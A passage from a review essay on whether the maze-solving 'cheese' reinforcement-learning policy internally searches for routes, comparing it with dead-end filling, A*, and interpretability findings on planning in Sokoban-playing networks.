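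The size of the filters doesn't limit the channels to nearby walls either. Together, the filters and pooling steps let a cell in the last convolutional layer depend on pixels up to about 70 away in every direction. The image is only 64 pixels wide, so every cell in that layer can depend on both ends of a large maze, which no cell halfway through the network can do. It is harder to determine what the network can compute about distant walls in the few layers it has.

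### Regularities of the maze generator

Betley noticed that half of the squares are the same in every random maze. Each side of the maze has an odd number of squares. If we number the columns and rows from zero, a square whose column and row are both even is always open, and one whose column and row are both odd is always a wall. Only the squares with one even and one odd number vary.

A 25 by 25 maze therefore has 169 squares that are always open and 144 that are always walls. The other 312 are possible links between neighbouring open squares. Joining 169 squares without making a loop takes 168 links, so 168 of the 312 are open and 144 are blocked. In effect, the mouse is in a 13 by 13 maze with thin walls, drawn on a larger grid.

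These rules let us infer whether some squares are open from the state of others. Suppose the squares at (1, 0) and (2, 1) are both walls. The square at (2, 0) is always open and lies on the edge of the maze, so its only other neighbour, (3, 0), must also be open, or (2, 0) would be sealed off.

They also limit where the mouse has to make decisions. A link has two open neighbours, on opposite sides, so the mouse can only go forwards or back on it. Every fork is on a square with two even coordinates. A rule for choosing among branches only has to work on those squares, and it can ignore the half of the grid that never changes.

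Betley wondered whether the network has separate circuits for different kinds of square, and whether a clear "go up" channel would exist in more random mazes. The networks trained by Abdel Sadek and colleagues would be a good place to look, because every square in their mazes had the same probability of being a wall. If direction channels appeared there too, they would be less likely to depend on the regularities of the original maze generator.

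### How a local rule can find a route

Even a rule that depends only on a square's neighbours can reveal a route if a program applies it repeatedly. *Cellular Automata for Solving Mazes* (Nayfeh, 1993) describes one such rule, dead-end filling. The program turns an open square into a wall if at least three of its four neighbours are walls, because such a square can't lie on a path between two other places. The start and the destination always stay open. In a maze without loops, repeating this until nothing changes leaves only the route.

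In the following maze, M is the mouse, C is the cheese and # is a wall. The edge of the maze also counts as a wall. Each number is the round in which the rule fills that square, and dots are squares that stay open.

```
1 2 3 2 1
# # 4 # #
. . . . .
. # # # .
M 2 1 # C
```

The cheese is directly to the right of the mouse, but the corridor in that direction is a dead end. Round 1 fills the last square of that corridor and the two top corners of the maze. Round 2 fills the squares next to them, including the one beside the mouse, so the mouse can now only go up. The square in the middle of the top row is a junction, so it stays open until both its side arms are filled. It fills in round 3, and the square below it fills in round 4, leaving the eight-step route to the cheese.

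No step in this process uses information from more than one square away or compares two routes. The correct first move appears after two rounds, although the route is eight steps long, because the mouse only needs the wrong branch to close. The number of rounds needed depends on how deep the wrong branches are.

A convolutional network could in principle carry out such a round. Let *n* be the number of walls among a square's four neighbours. Let *w* be 1 if the square itself is a wall and 0 if it is open, and let *m* be 1 if it holds the mouse or the cheese and 0 otherwise. The rule then amounts to adding

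max(0, *n* − 2 − 2*w* − 2*m*)

to *w*. An open square with three walls around it gets 1 and becomes a wall, while an open square with two gets 0 and stays open. Existing walls, the mouse and the cheese also get 0. This is a weighted sum of neighbouring values with negative results set to zero, which a convolutional filter can compute, and a residual unit adds such adjustments to its input anyway. The early layers seem to provide suitable inputs, since Trim and Grayston found that channels in the first layer respond to walls, paths and corners.

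Nobody has shown that the maze policy does this. The best evidence that a neural network can learn something similar comes from *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a short report on a network trained to mark the route between two points in 9 by 9 mazes. When the researcher ran it on a 33 by 33 maze and plotted its output over 40 iterations, the network seemed to mark dead ends and spread the marks inwards, passing each junction only once all but one of its branches were filled. The researcher inferred this from the plots and did not test it by altering the network's activations.

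That network is recurrent: it applies the same layers repeatedly, so it can run for more rounds in a larger maze. The maze policy uses each layer once. It has six residual units, so with one round per unit it could fill a dead end at most six squares deep. It might reach about twice that depth if it used regularities in the maze generator to treat a link and the open square beyond it as one step. Even six rounds is optimistic, because pooling makes each cell cover more than one square from the second block onwards. But a cell could also close off several squares at once by using its many channels to record which sides of a small area are connected. The six-square limit therefore applies only to this simple construction, and nobody has worked out the limit for the network itself.

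A policy with a limited number of rounds would handle short dead ends well but have trouble where two long branches part. At a decision square far from both the cheese and the corner, neither branch would close in time, so something else, such as the pull towards the top right, would have to determine the move. When the cheese is in the training region, the branches are often shorter, and more of them could close. This would fit Betley's finding that the direction channels point to the cheese more reliably in that region, but so would spatial heuristics tuned to that region during training. To distinguish these explanations, one could lengthen a dead-end branch one square at a time, leaving everything near the mouse unchanged, and check whether channel 121 stops indicating the correct direction at some length.

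## What evidence of planning looks like in comparable networks

Dead-end filling shows how a network could find a route. Work on Sokoban gives a better idea of what researchers would see inside a network that does. In this puzzle, an agent pushes four boxes onto four target squares. It can't pull them, so one careless push can make the level unsolvable, and the right first push may depend on pushes much later.

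In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined an agent that learned Sokoban from reward alone, with no built-in model of the game or search program. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans (sequences of possible future actions), evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. This is close to what search would mean in the maze policy, which also had to learn everything from reward.

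### Future moves stored by location

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (ICLR 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. In it, a team at FAR.AI analysed the internals of a Sokoban-playing network with 96 channels, each containing one number per square of the board.

The team labelled 59 of these as path channels. A high value on a square in a "box right" channel means when a box is on that square, the agent will push it right. If a box has to go down twice and then right twice, the first two squares of its route are active in a "down" channel and the next two in a "right" channel. Together, the channels contain the route before the agent carries it out. Some channels cover roughly the next 10 moves and others cover the moves 10 to 50 steps ahead, so the network can store two pushes in different directions for the same square.

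To check that these values reflect future moves, the team tried to predict them from the objects visible on the board. The correlation was below 0.2 for every channel. When they added the agent's and the boxes' future moves, the correlation rose to 0.66 for the channels about boxes and 0.51 for those about the agent.

Erasing what the path channels had carried over from the previous step left only what the network could recompute from a single observation. This lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Doing this to 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the difference doesn't come from the number of channels.

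### How a route grows and gets blocked

The team then looked at the kernels, the small filters that connect one set of channels to the next. Many of them copy activity from a square to its neighbour in the channel's direction. A push moves a box in the same way, so the weights contain part of a model of the game's moves.

In a simplified row of five squares, a box is on square 1 and a target is on square 5. The finished plan is a "right" on each of squares 1 to 4. Kernels that respond to the box activate square 1, and kernels that respond to the target activate square 4, where the last push starts. Other kernels extend the plan forward from the box to square 2 and backward from the target to square 3. This completes the plan in one round of extension, whereas extending it only from the box would take three.

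If square 3 is a wall, the network gives it a negative value, and the same kernels spread that value back along the path. This weakens the blocked plan and lets another emerge. When two plans need different moves on the same square, the channels for those moves suppress each other until the stronger one wins.

In one 20 by 20 level, the path growing backward from the target reached a fork, took the wrong branch and ran into a wall. Negative values then spread back to the fork, and the other branch became active and joined the path growing from the box. When the team forced the values near the wall to be positive, the network kept a plan that went through the wall.

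They repeated this edit in 512 levels where a planned move had lost more than half its activation in one step after a neighbouring square turned negative. Making the negative value positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels, but in only 48.9% in the short-term ones. They note that negative values in the short-term channels also come from competition between moves. The evidence that blocked squares cause pruning is therefore good for distant parts of a plan, but weaker for the next few moves.

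The network usually takes the shorter of two routes, but it doesn't seem to compare their lengths. In another experiment, the team gave it two partly finished plans, one 13 squares long and one 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer plan, whose activation was stronger when it reached the target. When the longer plan needed three more squares and the shorter one two, the network chose the shorter. Normally the shorter plan connects first and suppresses the other, so a preference for short paths can come from a planning process that never measures path distance.

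The FAR.AI team argues that the network has the four components of a search algorithm: a representation of states, a model of what each action leads to, a way to choose what to explore, and a way to value the resulting plans. They also call it a mesa-optimizer, a claim Langosco and colleagues were careful not to make about the maze networks. The way it values plans is the least conventional component, because every step reduces the agent's reward but the path channels don't record that penalty. Still, the network generates possible routes, drops those that hit obstacles and keeps one that connects a box to a target, which is enough to count as search.

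The team found the same kinds of channels and kernels in four other networks with the same design. Their explanation doesn't yet cover how the agent switches between boxes, or why moving the agent by one square or slightly changing an obstacle sometimes changes the plan.

### Making an agent take the long way round

Bush and colleagues had already found the same kind of evidence in a separately trained agent. They used probes to predict, for every square, whether the agent would later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction. Probes trained on the agent's activations did far better than probes trained on the board itself. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, the decoded plan became more accurate as the network kept computing.

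The researchers then edited the agent's plan. In one set of 200 levels, the agent could walk to the boxes by a short route or a long one. The researchers added the pattern for "never step here" to squares on the short route, and added the pattern for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long route. An edit counted as a success only if the agent took the long route and still solved the level. Depending on the layer, it did so in 90.1% to 98.8% of cases. In a second set, where the agent chose between two routes for a box, the success rate was 56.2% to 80.6%.

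Edits with random patterns of similar size worked about 30% of the time in the first set, though the rate varied widely between patterns, so some of the successes may come from just disturbing the short route. But the non-random edits specified only the first step of the long route, and in the examples the researchers show, the decoded plan changed to follow the rest of it as well.

The FAR.AI team used its own edits to test only whether it could change the agent's next action. It succeeded in 86.3% of cases by editing the channels for box movements. The highest success rate, 99.7%, came from editing channels that pass the next action on to the output and contain no information about the rest of the plan. Betley's direction channels in the maze policy resemble these, and a network could have such channels whether it had planned a route or followed a spatial heuristic.

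### Choosing between keys

Researchers can also redirect a network without finding a plan in it, as in the University of Cape Town thesis on Procgen's Heist. In that game, coloured keys open locks on the way to the gem, and the agent has to use them in the order blue, green, red.

The student found that the agent strongly preferred the blue key in a cross-shaped maze with one object in each arm and no locks. A planner trying to reach the gem would have had no reason to fetch a key first. The agent seems to have kept collecting objects in the order that was necessary in training.

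Raising every activation in one layer by the same amount made the agent prefer the green key instead, while subtracting 5.8 from each sent it to the red key first in 52% of cases. The student suggests that strongly negative values mark the areas the agent still has to visit, and that they rise towards zero as it collects the objects there. In one channel, the average rose from −12.6 to −0.8 over an episode. If so, raising all the values would make the layer resemble its state later in the game, when the blue key is gone. This doesn't explain why lowering them favours the red key, and the student is unsure about that too.

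A more precise edit set the activations in three arms of the maze to zero. The agent then always went to the remaining arm, although the walls had not changed. It still avoided the edited arms when the student shuffled the objects between them, so these values mark places rather than particular objects. Editing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough. The zeroing edit is better evidence than the uniform offset because zero is within the normal range of activations.

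These experiments show how the network selects a target, but not how the agent gets there. Once an edit has made one arm of the cross more attractive, the agent could reach it by computing a route or by following the corridor towards it. The student's direction probe doesn't help tell these apart, because it predicts only the next move, whereas the Sokoban probes predict moves all over the board.

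The negative values come closest to a plan, since they follow the corridors and mark where the agent still has to go. But marking places to visit isn't enough to make a route, and the student didn't show that the values put moves in order, or that the network tries one route and replaces it when it turns out to be blocked. The study wasn't designed to find out whether the network searches, so it may still do so. The study also covers only one game and a reduced network, and most of its results come from a single saved copy.

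*Searching for Goals*, a blog post about another small agent, makes the same distinction. It concludes that the agent has, at least in part, "retargetable goal-conditioned reflexes", but no long-horizon reasoning that someone could redirect in this way. Redirecting the mouse through channel 55 is likewise evidence that the policy represents a target, but it would work whether or not the policy searches.

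### Four tests for planning

Later papers disagree about what the research on the cheese policy examined. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) lists the study by Mini and colleagues among earlier investigations of planning mechanisms. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, which shares several authors with that paper, instead places it among studies that identify what a network represents without analysing the algorithm it has learned. The second description fits better. The Sokoban work suggests four tests that would go further, but a literature search found no study that fully carried out any of them on the cheese policy.

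Decoding future moves is the easiest test to try. The policy only has to output the next move, so if its activations also predicted which way the mouse would turn at a fork ten steps later, that would suggest it had computed more of the route. Predictions at corridor squares would be weak evidence, because the walls leave few possible moves there. The probe used to decode the moves would also have to be simple, since a powerful one could solve the maze itself from a representation of the walls. Betley's channels signal the next move, but I found no study that decoded later ones.

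Finding a learned model of moves requires looking at the weights. In the Sokoban network, the evidence was kernels that shift activity by one square in the direction of a move, and negative values that stop it at walls. In the maze policy, comparable evidence would be weights that spread activity from the cheese through open corridors. Trim and Grayston studied the activations of a maze network and mapped which parts of the image influenced its moves, but such maps can't show how the network combines those parts. The literature search found no study that examined the maze policy's weights for such a model.

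A plan that forms and changes is harder to find. The Sokoban network can work on a plan over several game steps, while the maze policy has no memory and would have to complete its plan in one pass through its layers. Researchers can still look for changes from layer to layer, as Bush and colleagues did in a Sokoban network with 24 residual blocks and no memory. The plan for the boxes became easier to decode until about the tenth block, and the plan for the agent's moves until about the sixteenth. In two of the four levels they show, the network had a working plan by the tenth block.

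Bush and colleagues call these results preliminary. One puzzling detail is that edits worked very well in the first block, although the plan was easier to decode in later blocks. They suggest that the network forms a first plan in the first block and then refines it. Such an early edit may instead change what the network detects on the board, and so affect the plan only indirectly.

I found no layer-by-layer study of this kind for the cheese policy. Such a study would have to account for the policy's coarse grids, because by the last convolutional layer a single cell covers about three maze squares in each direction. Trim and Grayston tested for one kind of plan, in which the mouse uses the top-right corner as an intermediate goal on its way to the cheese. They put the mouse in the corner, where the plan would have it turn towards the cheese, but the policy gave that move a probability of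 less than 10%.

Editing the plan is the most demanding test, because researchers must first find a plan to edit. They would need to change a planned move that the mouse hasn't reached yet, without changing the cheese's position or the next move, and see whether the mouse turned differently when it got there. Because the policy has no memory, it would recompute that move, so the edit would have to stay in place throughout the journey, as most of the Sokoban edits did. Edits to the cheese policy have so far changed the apparent position of the cheese, the pull towards the corner or the signal for the next move. The search found none that changed a later part of a route.

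A negative result on any of these tests would need careful interpretation, because planning is easy to miss. Bush and colleagues first failed to decode the moves of an agent that played a small version of Pac-Man, but succeeded after they restricted the prediction to the next 16 steps.

In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave groups of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked them whether it planned, without showing them the published findings. The best system recovered 75.8% of those findings on average, but missed that the network plans from both ends. Other systems recovered less than 20%, partly because early on they chose unsuitable things to probe for. A failed probe of the cheese policy might likewise mean only that the researchers looked for the wrong kind of plan.

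## Whether spatial heuristics rule out search

Since nobody has looked closely for planning inside the cheese policy, the case against search rests mainly on how the mouse chooses between the cheese and the corner. The argument goes like this:

1. A system that searches for a route to a target responds to path distance alone.
2. This policy also responds to straight-line distance and to the top-right corner.
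3. So this policy does not search for a route to a target.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but Mini and colleagues didn't draw it. In March 2023 they concluded that visual closeness to the cheese influences the policy's decisions, and that the policy hadn't learned a single wrong goal. In a follow-up analysis, they argued specifically against a mouse that assigns one fixed value to the cheese and another to the corner, and discounts both by the number of steps. A real effect of straight-line distance would rule out such a mouse, but one that valued its destinations differently could still search for a route.

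The second premise combines the corner's effect, which is clear, with the straight-line effect, which disappeared in one new sample. The corner's effect doesn't help the argument much, because a mouse can search for a route to the corner just as it can to the cheese. The argument therefore relies mostly on the straight-line effect, the less certain of the two.

### A search that uses straight-line distance

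The first premise is false as a general rule. A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, gives each square it reaches a score

f = g + h,

where g is the number of steps from the start and h is an estimate of the steps still to go. It always continues from the square with the lowest score. A common choice for h is the straight-line distance to the target. No path can be shorter than that, so h never overestimates, and this guarantees that the first complete path A* finds is a shortest one.

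Here are the scores for the small maze that illustrated dead-end filling. The mouse starts in the bottom-left corner and the cheese is in the bottom-right corner, 4 squares away in a straight line and 8 steps away along the corridors. Dots mark open squares that A* never scores.

```
 .    .    .    .    .
 #    #   8.6   #    #
6.5  6.6  6.8  7.2  8.0
5.1   #    #    #   8.0
4.0  4.0  4.0   #   8.0
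```

A* first follows the dead end towards the cheese, because those squares have the lowest scores. It then goes back to the other branch and follows it to the cheese. It examines 11 of the 17 open squares, counting the start and the cheese. A breadth-first search would examine at least 15.

In this example, straight-line distance affects only the amount of search work. There is only one route, so A* finds it whatever h is. A mouse that always finished its search would therefore show no straight-line effect, and the first premise would be true of that mouse.

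However, the policy has a fixed number of layers, which limits how long it can search. Suppose it had to stop A* early and compare the cheese with the corner using unfinished estimates. The lowest score among the squares still in A*'s queue is an estimate of the whole path's length. In the example, it starts at 4, the straight-line distance, and ends at 8, the path distance. After A* has explored four squares, it is about 6.5. A mouse that relied on these estimates would respond to both straight-line distance and path distance.

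The same thing would happen at the two decision squares described near the start. Before the search begins, the estimated distance to the cheese is 2 from A and 8 from B, so the cheese seems closer to A. If the search finishes, the estimates become 14 and 8, and the cheese is closer to B.

A limited A* search wouldn't necessarily produce the effect in the regressions. If the mouse gave up on the cheese whenever the search ran out of time, the effect would tend to reverse. For two walks of equal length, A* usually explores more wrong branches when the cheese is closer in a straight line, because more squares have low scores. So a straight-line effect is compatible with some kinds of search but isn't evidence for them.

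A mouse that searches may also choose its target by a crude rule. It could pick whichever of the cheese and the corner looks closer, or value cheese less the further it is from the corner, and then search exhaustively for a route. In either case, the regressions would show an effect of spatial cues even though the mouse searched on every move.

### What the prediction is worth

The argument is more convincing as a claim about probability. One would expect a straight-line effect if training had strengthened simple responses to nearby cheese, and the researchers say they predicted it for that reason. The search account needs an extra assumption to explain the effect, such as an early cutoff or a crude rule for choosing targets. Other things being equal, the effect therefore makes the simple-response account more probable.

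How much the heuristic account gains depends on how surprising the result would be if the policy searched. Suppose, for illustration, that the effect had a 70% chance of appearing if the policy used heuristics and a 35% chance if it searched. Observing the effect would then double the odds in favour of heuristics, so someone who started at even odds would end up at two to one. Doubts about whether the effect is real would bring the odds back towards even.

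There is little public record of the prediction. Shortly before the results appeared, Turner, posting as TurnTrout, asked readers in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* how likely it was that straight-line closeness would matter after controlling for the other distances. The team had already finished its first phase of experiments, and Turner withheld the team's own answers. The post shows that the researchers considered the question important before publishing, but we have to rely on their later account for what they had predicted.

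One reader gave a 70% chance that straight-line closeness to the decision square would matter and a 73% chance that path closeness would. A second reader guessed that *only* the straight-line distance to the cheese would matter, but also thought the network might work out which parts of the maze connect to the cheese. This reader therefore didn't treat the straight-line effect as a reason to expect a policy that computes no routes. The second reader had already talked to the team about its results, so these views are weak evidence of what people would have predicted independently.

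The heuristic account is also more complex than it first appears. A few spatial cues may be enough to choose a destination, but the policy still has to get the mouse through corridors that lead away from that destination. The direction channels depend on where corridors lead, so any account must include the computation behind them. The claim that heuristics are simpler is therefore fairly good for the choice between cheese and corner, but much weaker for navigation.

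### Guesses about the algorithm

TurnTrout also asked readers to guess how the trained network worked. One reader's answer was close to a pure set of heuristics. In it, many filters would each detect a particular offset between the mouse and the corner where the cheese usually was, and push the mouse toward that corner. Other filters would detect obstacles near the mouse and make moves into them less likely.

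This guess would explain the pull towards the top right, and it resembles Betley's later hypothesis in adding up separate pushes. But the filters would have to respond to distant walls to get the mouse through a long corridor that runs the wrong way, and the guess doesn't include that.

Another reader proposed a kind of diffusion, in which information spreads from the cheese and the mouse while the network summarises which small areas connect. The reader expected this to work best when the cheese was near the mouse, and to weaken faster with distance when the cheese was below the mouse or to its left, because the network had little practice with those directions in training. Beyond some distance, the reader expected the network to rely on heuristics such as "get to the top right corner first" instead.

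Suppose a signal spreads from the cheese along open corridors and keeps 80% of its strength at each step. It has about 17% left after 8 steps and 4% after 14. If the mouse goes for the cheese only when the signal is stronger than the pull towards the corner, path distance will matter far more than we would expect from the training discount of 0.999 per step.

Diffusion might also explain an effect of straight-line distance. In the later layers each cell covers several squares of the maze, so some of the signal could leak between corridors on opposite sides of a wall. Cheese just behind a wall would then attract the mouse more than other cheese at the same path distance. Nobody has shown that this happens, but if it does, one process could respond to both path distance and straight-line distance.

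Whether such a process would count as search is debatable. If the signal spreads along every open corridor and the mouse follows the branch where the signal arrives, the network is in effect extending paths from the cheese and selecting the one that reaches the mouse. This would be a textbook breadth-first search if the signal also counted steps. Yet the reader who proposed the process gave only a 0.5% chance that the network planned over a "single mesa objective", meaning one learned objective for the whole maze. So someone can doubt that the policy has a single objective and still expect it to do something much like search.

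The reader who expected only straight-line distance to matter suggested that the network divides the maze into small patches and records which points on each patch's edge connect inside it. It would then merge neighbouring patches into larger ones, keeping track of which points connect to the cheese, until it found which exit from the mouse's square leads there. This would not require listing any routes. The reader worried that large patches would take too much bookkeeping, and suggested that the network might do this only within about eight squares and otherwise rely on a bias towards the top right.

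Readers put the chance of a single objective anywhere from 0.5% to 80%. The person who proposed offset filters gave it 10%, with 60% for several goals that depend on the situation and 30% for something stranger. Given the same facts about training, readers found many different algorithms plausible, but we can't tell from their answers which one the policy uses.

### What each experiment shows

The experiments address three separate questions: how the policy chooses a destination, whether it represents a target, and how it computes a route. Trim and Grayston ran the last experiment in the table, Betley ran the one on direction channels, and Mini and colleagues ran the others.

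| Experiment | Choosing a destination | Representing a target | Computing a route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressions on distances | Distance from cheese to corner and path distance to cheese matter; straight-line distance to cheese may matter too | No direct evidence | Little evidence, because reaching the cheese depends on both choice and navigation |
| Longer walk to the cheese, same straight-line distance | The policy becomes less likely to choose the cheese | No direct evidence | Corridors affect the first move, but perhaps through their appearance |
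| Resampling the cheese-tracking channels | A different cheese position often changes the preferred branch | Strong evidence that later layers use the position | No evidence about how they use it |
| Clamping one cell of channel 55 | The mouse often prefers the marker to the real cheese | Strong near the usual route, weak in distant parts of the maze | The mouse gets around walls by an unknown method |
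| Subtracting the cheese vector | The mouse usually takes the branch to the corner instead | The vector depends on the cheese's position, not on the walls | Navigation to the corner still works |
| Adding the top-right vector | The corner becomes more attractive | Could be a place or a sign of an open corridor | The mouse can make final moves it didn't favour before |
| Direction channels | They often favour the corner when the cheese is outside the training region | They signal a move, not a location | They depend on where corridors lead; nobody knows how far |
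| Choice between up and left | No test of cheese against corner | No direct evidence | A fixed preference for up and right can't explain the move left |

The experimental results are most consistent on the choice of destination. Changing either the maze or the policy's activations can send the mouse to the corner instead of the cheese, and the mouse usually still navigates successfully. This suggests that the policy's preference for a destination is at least partly separate from its ability to navigate.

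They are also evidence that the mouse represents a target, but the evidence is stronger for the cheese than for the corner. The mouse might represent the cheese as a place and the corner only as a direction.

The findings on navigation are harder to fit together. The cheese vector, taken halfway through the network, doesn't seem to depend on the walls, but the direction channels in the last convolutional layer do. Somewhere between these layers, the network combines the cheese's position with the layout of the corridors. We would expect to find a route computation there, but these experiments provide the least evidence about that part of the network.

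### Several goals or one objective

Mini and colleagues interpret the policy as pursuing several context-dependent goals. In the follow-up analysis, the researchers suggested that heuristic submodules might form coalitions, with voting power that varies by situation. A single utility function could perhaps reproduce the same choices, but they suspected it would need a strange mixture of distances. They acknowledged that some simple function might still work and said such models "deserve a fair shot".

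They also suspected that the mouse's priorities change as it moves. If the mouse discounted two fixed values by path distance, its preference for the cheese could only grow as it walked from the decision square towards the cheese, because each step would bring it one step closer to the cheese and one step further from the corner. But its straight-line distance to the cheese can increase along the way. The corridor to the cheese from decision square A might begin by leading away from it, and a mouse attracted by visual closeness could lose interest and turn back.

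The researchers pointed out that data from decision squares can't show whether this happens. The maps of the policy's preferred moves are more useful because they cover every square. But even a reversal wouldn't rule out search, since a mouse that repeated a limited search at every step might get a different estimate after moving.

A reader of the follow-up analysis disagreed with its emphasis on contextual goals. The reader asked whether a larger network with a different architecture and enough training would learn an explicit path-finding algorithm such as A*, and thought such a network would get the cheese more often, perhaps after a sudden jump in performance. On this view, as the system improves, it becomes simpler and more accurate to describe it as a "consequentialist" that seeks cheese by choosing actions for their results. If this is right, the cheese policy is too weak to tell us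 much about more capable agents.

Turner replied that the network wasn't weak at this task, since it had learned to reach the cheese reliably in training and looked competent on video. He also objected to treating contextual goals and consequentialism as opposites. He distinguished making decisions based on modelled consequences from running a "relatively crisp search procedure" to optimise the same objective in every situation. An agent could have several contextual goals and still consider consequences when pursuing each.

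The two then discussed DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning algorithm that learns a model of its environment and uses it to train a policy. The reader was willing to bet at even odds that an agent trained this way would get the cheese in more than 90% of test mazes, and gave a 20% chance that it would get the cheese in more than 99%. Turner said he would be somewhat surprised by the first result and very surprised by the second.

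The reader later put more of the blame on the training task, and predicted that even a slight change to it might produce a mouse that simply looked for cheese. Later results from Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that this prediction is right for methods that select training levels well, but too optimistic for ordinary training.

None of this would settle whether the policy searches. A mouse that always reached the cheese would have a more consistent destination, but could still find its way by filling dead ends or by some other method. *From Pixels to BFS* (2026) gives an example of how little a success rate reveals about method. GPT-5.5 solved 96% of its mazes and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 79%. People trace a path through such a maze by eye, but the models turned the image into a text grid and tried paths step by step, using thousands of tokens. They stopped when a path was too long for the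 token budget.

Those models did search, and their success depended on path length because the search had a limit. The cheese policy might also do worse on long paths, either because it runs out of layers or because a simple cue gets weaker with distance. We can't distinguish these explanations from the scores alone.

### Only one route to the cheese

The most obvious behavioural test of route planning is to give the mouse two routes to the same place and see whether it takes the shorter one. The original mazes have no loops, so they contain only one route between any two places.

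At a decision square, the mouse is choosing between two destinations. We therefore can't infer from the effect of path distance there whether it would prefer the shorter of two corridors leading to the same piece of cheese.

Opening one more link between corridors would create a loop, giving some pairs of squares a second route. But the policy was never trained on mazes with loops. If it took the longer route, it might lack a way to compare routes, or its usual computation might have failed in an unfamiliar kind of maze.

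Dead-end filling would work in every maze without loops. In a maze with loops, two branches can both lead to the cheese. Dead-end filling would leave both open, so the mouse would need another rule to choose between them.

The mazes built by Abdel Sadek and colleagues can contain loops, and an optimal policy there may follow any of the shortest paths. These mazes suit this test better, although the results would apply to their networks, not to network 5. A preference for the shorter route also wouldn't prove that a network compares lengths, as the Sokoban network in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* shows.

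### Looking for search and not finding it

Failing to find search is evidence against it only if the study would probably have found it. Suppose search has a prior probability *q*, and a study detects it with probability *p* if it is there and never reports it by mistake. After a negative result, the probability of search is

*q*(1 − *p*) / (1 − *pq*).

Suppose we start with a 50% probability that the policy searches. If a study with a 90% chance of detecting search finds none, that probability falls to about 9%. If the study had only a 10% chance of detecting it, the probability falls to about 47%. Most experiments on the cheese policy are closer to the second case, because they tested what influences the mouse's destination or next move. Without the planning tests that researchers have used on Sokoban networks, the lack of a positive finding is not strong evidence against search.

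Turner's argument about the architecture, by contrast, would give a reason to expect that search is absent. He told the reader who asked about A* that search seemed very awkward to represent in deep convolutional networks, and that he considered an explicit path-finding algorithm "basically ruled out" unless the architecture changed a lot. A proof of this for the policy's 15 layers would be much better evidence against search than the regressions.

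Turner's view is so far only an informed judgement, and the planning found in convolutional Sokoban networks makes it less convincing as a general claim. But the best evidence of that planning comes from networks with memory, so Turner may still be right about the cheese policy.

*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) studied agents in a foraging environment called ForageWorld and found patterns related to planning and memory that simple performance scores didn't reveal. The agents had no explicit world model, so a search for one would have missed these patterns. This is a reason for caution about negative results, but planning-like behaviour in recurrent agents isn't evidence that a policy without memory generates and selects routes.

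The opposite mistake is also possible. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* began as a study of networks that plan, in the hope of finding mesa-optimizers, but found what looked like dead-end filling. That result is stronger evidence about whether the network searches than a failed attempt to decode a plan would be, because dead-end filling is a specific alternative that accounts for the routes.
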